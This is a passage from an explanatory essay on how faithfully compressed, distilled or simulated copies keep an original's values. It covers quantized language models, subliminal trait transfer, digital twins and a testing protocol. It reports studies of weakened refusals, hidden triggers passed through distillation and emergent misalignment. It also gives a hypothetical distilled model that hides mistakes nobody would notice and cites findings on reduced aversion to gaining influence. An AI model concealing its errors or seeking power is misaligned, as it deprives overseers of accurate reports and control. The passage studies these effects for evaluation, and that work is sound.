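| Original | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
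| Rounded | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Two smallest weights deleted | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.17 |

Rounding moved no weight by more than 0.04, but all four happened to round down, and the output changed sign. If that sign determined a yes-or-no decision, the copy would give the opposite answer. With thousands of weights, the errors mostly cancel, as independent errors do, but a decision this close can still flip.

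### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose that on 5 percent of questions the original is right and the copy is wrong, and on another 5 percent the reverse is true. The two have the same accuracy, but at least 10 percent of their answers differ. The share may be higher, because they can also give different wrong answers to the same question.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of quantizing language models. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. The margin over the second choice was usually wider for right answers than for wrong ones, which helps explain why quantization didn't spoil many more right answers than it fixed. On a broad multiple-choice exam, one four-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model changed 5 percent of the original's right answers and 13 percent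 of its wrong ones.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), up to 0.92 percent of 2,400 decisions changed when the weights kept their full precision and only the serving software, the batching or other technical details differed. Eight-bit copies made with a common method changed about 1 percent of the decisions, and four-bit copies changed between 3.5 and 5.8 percent. If we take the background variation at full precision as the limit L, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for brains, an eight-bit copy comes close to passing and a four-bit copy fails.

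### Close preferences flip first

Reward models provide the clearest evidence about preferences. They score possible answers so that other models can learn from the scores or a program can pick the best answer. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed eight reward models to four bits per weight and compared their choices on 2,985 pairs of answers before and after compression. In one model with a billion weights, 119 preferences reversed, but its accuracy only fell from 88.41 to 88.38 percent because 60 choices went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right.

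Let m be the difference between the original's scores for two answers, and σ the typical size (standard deviation) of the change that quantization makes to such differences. If these changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance that a preference reverses is

P(reversal) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference with almost no margin reverses half the time. With a margin of σ it reverses 16 percent of the time, and with a margin of 2σ only 2 percent.

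In the reward models, 89 to 100 percent of the reversals had margins below 2σ, which supports the earlier reasoning that strong preferences should survive larger copying errors than weak ones. Within one family, the smallest model had margins this small on 25 percent of its choices, and the largest on 7 percent. The formula predicted too few reversals for one chat model that Shewale and colleagues used as a judge. That model reversed 38 percent of its choices rather than the predicted 24 percent, including some with wide margins.

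Near-ties matter most when a model picks from many options. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, compression changed which solution they chose in 15 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model and method. The final numerical answer changed in only 3 to 10 percent of cases, because many of the solutions reached the same answer.

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition that developers deliberately train into chat models. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models, of up to about 7 billion weights, with less compressed versions. In nine of the 45, the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

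The damage depended on the compression method as well as the number of bits. In one family of formats, refusals changed by less than 3 points at four bits or more and by up to 16 points at two bits. With two other four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, they changed by as much as 57 and 51 points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, at four bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost less accuracy on medical exam questions than any other model tested (1.7 percent) but had the largest drop in refusals of harmful medical requests (17.8 percent).

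Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a change in the opposite direction. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 mostly harmful requests, and its four-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. An eight-bit copy showed no clear change.

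Kaya then altered the original model's weights in other ways to find out whether the size of the rounding error or its exact pattern was responsible.

| Change to the weights of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in requests fulfilled (points) |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Same errors, shuffled (three versions) | −7.3, −6.0, −1.0 |
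| Random noise of the same size (three versions) | +0.3, +0.8, +6.5 |

A simple approximation accounts for much of this. If the effects of the errors in single weights add up, the change in behavior is

Δ ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_N e_N

where eᵢ is the error in weight i and gᵢ is how strongly the behavior depends on that weight. Halving every error halves Δ, and reversing every error reverses it, although in the experiment the reversed effect was weaker. If the errors are random with an average of zero, Δ is also zero on average, but a single set of errors can still move the behavior several points either way. Whoever copies a system gets one set of errors, not the average of many.

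This may help explain why two tests of the same model disagree. With AWQ compression, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell by 23 percentage points in Kadadekar's test but barely changed in Kaya's. The tests used different requests and different compressed files, and two files made by the same method can contain different rounding errors.

### Honesty, bias and character

Compression can also leave a model's knowledge intact but change how the model uses it. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested models quantized to between two and four bits. The models' internal activity still differed between true and false statements, but misleading instructions easily led them to give false answers, which a test of knowledge alone would have missed.

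Compression can increase or decrease a model's social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 compressed versions of ten models on 13 sets of questions. Up to 21 percent of the answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. Bias grew by up to 18.6 percent for some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1 percent for others. As with reward models, uncertain answers switched most often. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) also found no consistent increase in stereotypes, but the text written by an 8-billion-weight model became less varied.

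In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a 60-item Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Four of the originals were ENFJ, a type the test associates with warmth and guidance, and two were ENTJ. The type stayed the same in 9 of 12 four-bit copies. At two bits all six models were ENFJ, so the two ENTJ models had become like the rest. Filling in a fly's missing properties with averages would similarly make it more like other flies, though two models are little evidence. Because most of the originals already shared a type, a copy that keeps its type may still have lost much of what made its original distinctive.

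Pruning harms character more than quantization does. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models and their compressed copies play fictional characters in 1,785 conversations. Copies with half the weights in their main layers deleted kept 81 to 88 percent of the original scores for knowledge of the character, but only 75 percent of the score for behaving like it. Their answers to psychological questionnaires also drifted further than those of quantized copies. Compression tended to raise scores for the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

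### Do values or capabilities degrade first?

Kadadekar's nine versions refused less often while their text quality held. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found the opposite in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. It refused 98 percent of directly harmful requests at every level of compression down to about one bit per weight, while its score on a broad exam fell from 95 to 88 percent.

Ferrara also found stereotypes in about a quarter of the model's open-ended answers, which neither the refusal test nor a multiple-choice bias test had revealed. Most of this bias was probably there before compression, since an independent judge found stereotypes in 24 percent of answers at four bits and 27 percent at one bit. The paper, however, presents it as a side effect of compression.

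Part of the disagreement may come from the measures used. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. A small error changes the gap between a model's scores for two options in proportion to the error's size. The usual measure of divergence between two models' predictions grows with the square of the error, because it averages over all the options and is lowest when nothing has changed. Halving the error therefore halves the number of flips, where the copy chooses a different option from the original, but reduces the divergence to a quarter.

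Kaya's result with a half-size error fits this pattern. Halving the error cut the loss in predicting the original's own replies, a measure close to divergence, from 0.038 to 0.005, but more than half of the shift in compliance remained. So when errors are small, individual decisions, whether moral or arithmetic, seem to degrade before average text quality does. Ferrara's comparison is fairer in this respect because refusals and exam answers are both decisions. The safest reading is that neither values nor capabilities reliably degrade first, and that good scores on one are weak evidence about the other.

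### Compressing with a chosen behavior in view

Many compression methods do better than rounding each weight to the nearest grid point or deleting the smallest weights. Engineers run sample text, called calibration data, through the original and record the inputs X that reach each layer. As Ning and colleagues describe for a pruning method, the software then looks for compressed weights W′ that keep the layer's outputs close to those of the original weights W:

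minimize ‖WX − W′X‖²

Suppose two weights are both 0.14, the grid step is 0.1, and the inputs to both weights are always 1 in the calibration data. Rounding both weights to 0.1 gives an output of 0.2 instead of 0.28. Rounding one of them up to 0.2 gives 0.3, which is closer, but that weight is now off by 0.06, more than half the grid step. If a new text activates only that weight, the output will be further off than with ordinary rounding. The fits to the invented fly foods had the same weakness.

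The choice of calibration data therefore affects which behaviors survive. Ferrara suspects that text chosen to preserve capabilities does not lead the software to protect the weights that restrain bias. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) makes a similar point about refusals and proposes making their preservation an explicit goal of compression.

Protecting selected parts of the network can help. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that spares circuits involved in refusing harmful requests. At a pruning ratio of 30 percent, three models refused more often with this method than with an otherwise comparable one that used the same amount of computation. The increase was as much as 50 percent.

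Other methods change the behavior on purpose, which may make the model safer but also makes it a less faithful copy. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety behavior by shifting a model's internal activity on harmful requests while preserving it on ordinary ones. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), deleting selected weights raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 percent without harming language comprehension.

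### From rounded weights to scanned brains

The finding about margins should apply to brains too, because it depends on how close a decision is, not on what kind of system makes it. The amount of error that a compressed model tolerates does not apply to brains, because rounding error is known for every weight and bounded for weights within the grid's range. In a connectome, nobody knows the error in any particular connection, and many connections are missing.

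Pruning is more like a bad scan, but it is less damaging. Good pruning software deletes the weights whose loss does the least harm on the calibration data, while tracing loses synapses on thin twigs regardless of their function. Pruned models in these studies also kept at least half their weights, a far larger share than the proportion of synapses that BANC captures. The effects of deletion can also be harder to predict than those of rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision-making models, found that the average shift in a model's probabilities predicted the number of flipped decisions well after rounding but poorly after deletion.

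Even a heavily quantized model performs the same operations as its original, with less precise numbers. A fly model without electrical synapses or neuropeptides lacks whole operations, and the damage from that has no limit comparable to the one the grid step places on rounding error. Recordings of the animal's neural activity could serve as calibration data, but to protect a particular preference, they would have to include situations in which the animal acted on it.

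## Copies trained on behavior, from distilled models to simulated people

The choice of situations matters even more in distillation, where the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The student can be smaller than the teacher or have a different internal structure.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Let p(y|x) be the teacher's probability for token y after the text x, and q(y|x) the student's. Training tries to minimize a loss, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the training texts:

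L = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

L is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's on every training text. Some developers add other terms. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues give half the weight to this divergence and half to matching reference answers. Developers who can see only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, train the student to imitate that text.

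L is an average over the training texts only, so it can be zero no matter what the student would do with other texts.

### A rare choice

Suppose a teacher model handles customer accounts and reports 95 percent of its mistakes, whether or not anyone else would notice them. The table shows three hypothetical students. The last two columns give each student's loss, first when the training set contains only mistakes that someone else would notice, and then when one mistake in 10,000 is one that nobody else would notice.

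| | Reports noticeable mistakes | Reports mistakes nobody would notice | Loss, noticeable mistakes only | Loss, 1 in 10,000 unnoticeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Student B | 95% | 10% | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Student C | 93% | 93% | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

Students A and B match the teacher perfectly in training, but B hides nearly all the mistakes it could hide without being caught. Adding one rare case to the training data barely raises B's loss. B's divergence on that case is about 2.0, but the case is so rare that it adds only 0.0002 to the average. Student C, which is almost as honest as the teacher in every case, has a loss 17 times as high as B's.

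In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". The teachers refused 99 to 100 percent of such requests and otherwise behaved normally. Student models that learned from the teachers' written answers refused at most 3 percent of requests containing the trigger.

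Students that instead matched the teachers' full probabilities on everyday instructions refused 19 to 85.5 percent of the time, although they had never seen an example of the triggered refusal. The teachers probably became slightly more likely to refuse whenever part of the trigger appeared, a change that was visible in their probabilities but almost never in their written answers. Students that matched the full probabilities on prompts about number sequences refused only 2 to 9 percent of the time.

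Broad knowledge passed to students more easily than this conditional habit. One small student was trained only on number sequences from its teacher. It scored 56.3 percent on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, when the teacher had practiced on such exam questions, and 47.4 percent when the teacher had not. Training had therefore changed the student's answers about science, which the loss did not constrain.

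### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the cat.

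In their version of the experiment, Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a copy of itself that favored wolves.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates it. Both weights start at zero, the numbers the model outputs depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on b alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, which also shifts its numbers by 1. The student starts from zero and trains only on those numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has half the teacher's preference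 for owls.

With many weights, let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. If the loss is the squared difference in outputs, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student's first step cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The step may be tiny, or zero if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs for those inputs. A student from another base model has no such guarantee, because its preference for owls may depend on a weight that does not affect the numbers it generates.

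### How much the shared start matters

The original experiments found no transfer between models with different starting points. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated those experiments with small open models and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which a student showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and measured the gain in those runs. The first five rows are for Pythia models.

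| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can therefore transfer between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to parts of the signal that are specific to one model. Richer text may help, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits transferred between models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

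The effect can be fragile even between identical models. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the wolf-loving student had seen in training, it mentioned wolves in about 13 percent of its answers instead of 50. Transfer also depended on the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers often train instead of the whole model. It vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the adapter cannot be the whole explanation.

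A student model can also inherit weakened safety training from its teacher even when the training data is harmless. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), students learned from a teacher whose safety training had been severely weakened, and their refusals fell by between a quarter and three fifths as much as the teacher's had.

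### Values learned from ordinary schoolwork

Two studies from October 2026 trained models on ordinary exam questions instead of number sequences, and tested dispositions closer to what people call values.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made a harm-avoiding version and a harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B. They tested both on scenarios in which a software agent must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-avoiding version chose safety in 56 percent of the scenarios and the harm-accepting version in 25 percent. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, none of which contained a harmful request or a refusal.

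The teachers were 31 points apart, and students trained on their answers reproduced much of that gap. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59 percent of the scenarios after learning from the first teacher and 31 percent after learning from the second, which is about 88 percent of the gap. Granite-4.1-8B, from another developer, avoided harm in 52 and 28 percent, or about 75 percent of the gap. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost no effect from those teachers.

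Much of the signal was in the roughly 2 percent of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", so a person reading the answers would have been unlikely to notice the signal. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap from 28 to 20 points in one student and from 23 to 10 in the other.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teacher models on survey questions until each sided with one political, educational or religious group. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, and student models trained on those answers. In every combination of teacher, subject and student, the student leaned the same way as its teacher, including on survey questions the teacher had never trained on. The students came from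 three model families, and the size of the lean varied.

Liu and colleagues also instructed models that leaned Democratic to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since their first stage of training switched on 14 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 39 percent for models that had started neutral and acquired the lean later. Two copies with the same survey answers could therefore differ greatly in how easily an instruction can change those answers.

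### Refusals that wear away

A student can also lose dispositions that it had before distillation. Budathoki and colleagues used harmless instructions to distill safety-trained teachers into three student models that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests. On one test, the student Gemma-2-2B complied with 16 percent of harmful requests before distillation and 51 percent afterward.

The damage depended on the special markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. When both teacher and student had the markers in their input during distillation, Gemma ended up at 51 percent. When only one of them did, Gemma stayed between 17 and 18 percent.

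Distilling a model from a reasoning teacher can change some behaviors much more than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers with ordinary versions of the same models. Toxic language rose from 17.7 to 20.3 percent, stereotyped answers from 4.9 to 10.5 percent, and refusals of harmless questions about ethics from 0.5 to 32 percent.

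These studies used different models and tests, so they do not show how values rank by how long they last. The clearest difference is that students often pick up part of a disposition that affects many of the teacher's outputs, but mostly miss dispositions that appear only under rare conditions. Refusals are also harder to preserve because training on harmless data does little to reinforce them.

Developers who want to transfer a character on purpose use questions that directly address it. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model receives a written description of a character and answers questions in that role, and a student model learns to prefer those answers to its own. Training was much more efficient with questions written for each trait than with general conversation.

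### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow topic can change its behavior far outside that topic. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after training only on insecure computer code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

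Later work produced emergent misalignment with other training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27, 35 and 27 percent of prompts from other areas, respectively.

Domingues and colleagues checked whether their test questions, many of which invite bad behavior, could explain such results. Matching models they trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. They also scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often scored very differently on the individual behaviors, so a single score would not show which values had changed.

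Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to cure it at once, but that differences in answer length explained most of the apparent cure.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could partly predict where emergent misalignment would appear. They compared the original model's internal activity on each test question with its activity on the training data. The less similar the two were, the less harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, cut the rate of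 misaligned answers by about half.

Errors in a behavioral record may therefore spread to other parts of a copy's behavior. A model trained on a person's emails from ten years of hard bargaining might treat friends more harshly than that person ever did. This is an inference from models trained on deliberately bad examples, and ordinary emails would presumably have a weaker effect.

### Simulating a particular person

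Researchers usually simulate an individual by prompting a language model rather than training it on the person's data. They put the person's interview or survey answers into the prompt and instruct the model to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of scoring such twins that accounts for people's own inconsistency. The researchers repeated their questions after two weeks and divided the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. The first version, from 2024, reported 85 percent on this scale. A revised version uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and covers 1,052 American adults, each interviewed for two hours.

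| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the group | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given only demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 92 percent looks less impressive because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent (first row). From that baseline, the best twins closed two thirds of the gap to the person's own consistency, which is still a real gain in knowledge of the individual.

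The twins' accuracy on surveys did not extend to choices about money. The same people played five games with real payments, in which they could share, trust or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting a person's choices was 0.29 for twins with the full interview and survey, and 0.27 for twins with only demographics. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the people themselves differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. For anyone who wants to preserve a person's generosity, this is a greater concern than the survey results.

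### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A set of twins can match a population's overall statistics without matching any person in it. If two people answer 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale and their twins answer 6 and 2, the average and spread are the same, but each twin is off by four points.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of individual accuracy so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They took twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared each person with their twin. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the scale. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), an earlier study of these twins had put their accuracy at 88 percent of the human ceiling and found too little variety in their answers.

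| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with demographics alone. Accuracy can be high without any knowledge of the individual, since a twin that always answers 5 is off by only a sixth of the scale when the person answers 6. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher, and it was weak, at 0.20.

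The twins were not especially good at predicting group averages either, missing them by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only ten people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar weakness when models predicted personality from people's writing. The predictions often stayed close to the population average, and a low average error was not evidence that a model had captured the individual.

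Park and colleagues got better results partly because they used a newer model and partly because their questions were closer to the interview material. The interviews contained the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Like the distilled students, a twin is most reliable on questions close to the recorded behavior.

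### A scan or a record of behavior

The best argument for scanning is that nobody has to think of the right questions. A person who has never had to choose between a friend and the law may not know what they would do, in which case no interview can record it. But whatever would determine their choice is somewhere in their brain, and a sufficiently good scan would include it. The feeding model of Shiu and colleagues gives this some support, since it correctly predicted responses that nobody had tuned it to produce.

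The best argument for behavioral copying is that it does not require understanding the brain. A person's answer about whether they would lie for a friend already reflects any receptors, peptides and electrical synapses that affect it, including those a scan might miss. The original person is also still alive, so researchers can question them again wherever the copy seems doubtful. The method already works to some extent. Digital twins can predict many of a person's survey answers, while no model built from a scan has yet been shown to preserve a preference that distinguishes one fly from another.

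Brain models usually fill gaps in their data with averages for the species, while digital twins fill them with the language model's default tendencies. When Park and colleagues gave twins only demographics, the twins' answers matched those of a simulation of no specific person 75 percent of the time, and those of the person they represented only 61 percent of the time. With full interviews and surveys, the figures were 64 and 73 percent.

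Subliminal learning is unlikely to fill those gaps with the person's unrecorded values. The effect is strong mainly between models that share a starting point, and a person and a language model do not share one. The exam studies show that some dispositions can pass between different models, but the teachers in those studies supplied thousands of answers, and both teachers and students were language models.

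For common opinions, behavioral copying is clearly ahead today. For values that matter mostly in rare situations, scanning has the better case in principle, because a behavioral copy can reproduce every recorded choice and still be student B. That advantage depends on removing the shared errors in current maps, which could distort common choices as well as rare ones.

Researchers could also combine the methods, using the scan to limit the possible circuits and the person's recorded choices to select among them. In the invented food example, watching the fly accept or refuse the new food once would have ruled out one of the two fits. Researchers would have to record such choices before the scan.

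## Testing a copy before relying on it

Testers need a record of the original's choices as well, because they have to compare the copy's choices with them. If copying destroys the original, they have to plan the whole test before the scan. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which values the copy has to keep and, for each one, the largest acceptable difference from the original.
2. Test the original at least twice to find out how much it differs from itself.
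3. Test the copy in situations that nobody used to build it.
4. Give the same test to controls that should fail.
5. Change the uncertain parts of the copy slightly and repeat the test.
6. Calculate how high a failure rate the results still allow.

### Setting limits before seeing results

Deciding how far a copy may differ from its original means deciding how much risk to accept, which no measurement can settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, compares this decision to the one behind aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and argues that such limits should be set publicly and in advance. Otherwise, a tester could look at the results and then choose a limit that the copy meets.

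Kaplan (2026) did this for compressed language models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*. Before generating any text, Kaplan wrote a prediction for each compressed version into the analysis program and chose 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale as the smallest difference that would matter.

Each value needs its own limit, because an average can hide a large change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven dispositions. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the model's willingness to turn down extra resources and influence fell by about 18 points.

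### Comparing the original with itself

In the compression study, Kaplan ran the unmodified model twice on 40 hard math and programming problems. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31. A copy that agreed with the original on 31 problems would be as consistent with it as the original is with itself.

The variation between runs also determines how small a change the test can detect. In the study of dispositions, Kaplan estimates that a test would catch a change of 2.8 standard errors 80 percent of the time, and smaller changes less often. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the same answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent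 models.

A small or noisy test often finds no difference even when there is one. Suppose the largest acceptable difference is 5 points and the copy scores 1 point below the original. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2, the copy passes. If it runs from −9 to +7, the tester needs more questions, because the true difference could be well over 5 points.

### Situations nobody used to build the copy

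Testers should ask what the method used to build the copy left undetermined, and test that. New examples of a familiar kind are not enough, as the invented fly foods showed. For a distilled model, this could mean testing how it handles mistakes nobody else would notice. For a model fitted to recordings of well-fed flies, it could mean testing how it behaves when hungry.

The test should also cover every setting in which people will run the copy. Some language models can write out their reasoning before answering, and users can turn this off to save money. Kaplan compared two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one trained on three-quarters harmful medical advice and the other only on correct advice. The rates at which they turned down extra resources and influence differed by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four fifths of the change.

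### Controls that should fail

A copy's good score is weak evidence that it kept the original's values if a system without those values would score as well. The table shows hypothetical results from two tests of the same copy.

| System | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 90 | 90 |
| Original, second run | 88 | 91 |
| Copy | 87 | 87 |
| Generic model | 86 | 60 |
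| Original, deliberately damaged | 89 | 72 |

With a limit of 5 points, the copy passes both tests, but only the second is evidence that it kept the value.

The right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that the wiring produces a behavior, the control is a network with the same number of connections but random partners, like the rewired fly that found 18 percent of the odor sources. If the claim is that the copy kept an individual's values, the control should be a model of the typical animal or person, or a copy of a different individual. Either control must be able to do the task, because otherwise its failure is not evidence about preferences.

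Testing deliberately damaged copies shows what a test would miss. Kaplan trained versions of the model on data in which 1 to 100 percent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning on, the test of self-interest detected no change in versions trained on up to 75 percent harmful advice, but a clear change from 90 percent. Without these versions, a tester could have taken good scores as evidence that the training had changed little.

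### Changing the copy on purpose

Next, the tester changes the uncertain parts of the copy and checks whether its values stay the same. The first check in the table applies to any copy with adjustable weights, and the others apply to copies made from a connectome.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Make all weights 1 percent stronger, then 1 percent weaker | A shared error of this size ruined the trained compass networks, and real maps have larger ones |
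| Rebuild the copy from a second reconstruction of the same images | Two synapse detectors can disagree almost as much as two flies differ |
| Change the synapse floor, for example from five to one | The floor removes real connections along with false ones |
| Vary each imputed property within its uncertainty | The value may depend on a guess |
| Halve the time step of the simulation | Linssen and Koene warn that too large a step can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony |

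For the second check, the team should repeat the entire building procedure, including any tuning. When the team varies imputed properties, it should change related ones together, because the transmitter classifier tends to mislabel whole groups of neurons. Flipping the signs of scattered single neurons would therefore underestimate the risk.

A copy that fails the 1 percent check may still have the right settings, but they would have to be accurate to within 1 percent, and nobody can measure a connectome that precisely. Passing every check doesn't show that the model includes everything that matters, because all the variants lack whatever the original model lacks. If none of them has electrical synapses, their agreement is no evidence that electrical synapses don't matter.

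### Measuring what happens inside

Testers should compare internal quantities as well as actions, since a fly's valence can fall by two thirds without changing where it goes. Kaplan also measured internal activity associated with seeking power in the version of Qwen trained on three-quarters harmful advice. This activity had shifted 71 percent as far as in the version trained entirely on harmful advice, although the model's answers with reasoning on had hardly changed.

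A model can change internally without its values changing. Training on correct advice alone moved the same measure about twice as far as then adding harmful content did, yet it did not make the model's behavior more self-interested. The tester therefore needs a control that has gone through a similar but harmless change.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing brain models with real brains on both behavior and neural activity. A model passes if it differs from real brains no more than those brains differ from each other. By this measure, models of one visual area in macaques reach about 90 percent of the similarity between animals, while models of part of the frontal cortex fall far short.

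This standard is sensible for a model of a species but too lenient for a copy of an individual. If animals vary randomly around an average, two of them typically differ from each other by √2 times as much as one of them differs from the average. A model of the average animal would therefore be well within the limit, even though it contains nothing that distinguishes one animal from another.

### How much a clean record proves

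Suppose a copy makes the wrong choice with probability p, and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that the result still allows, at 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5 percent:

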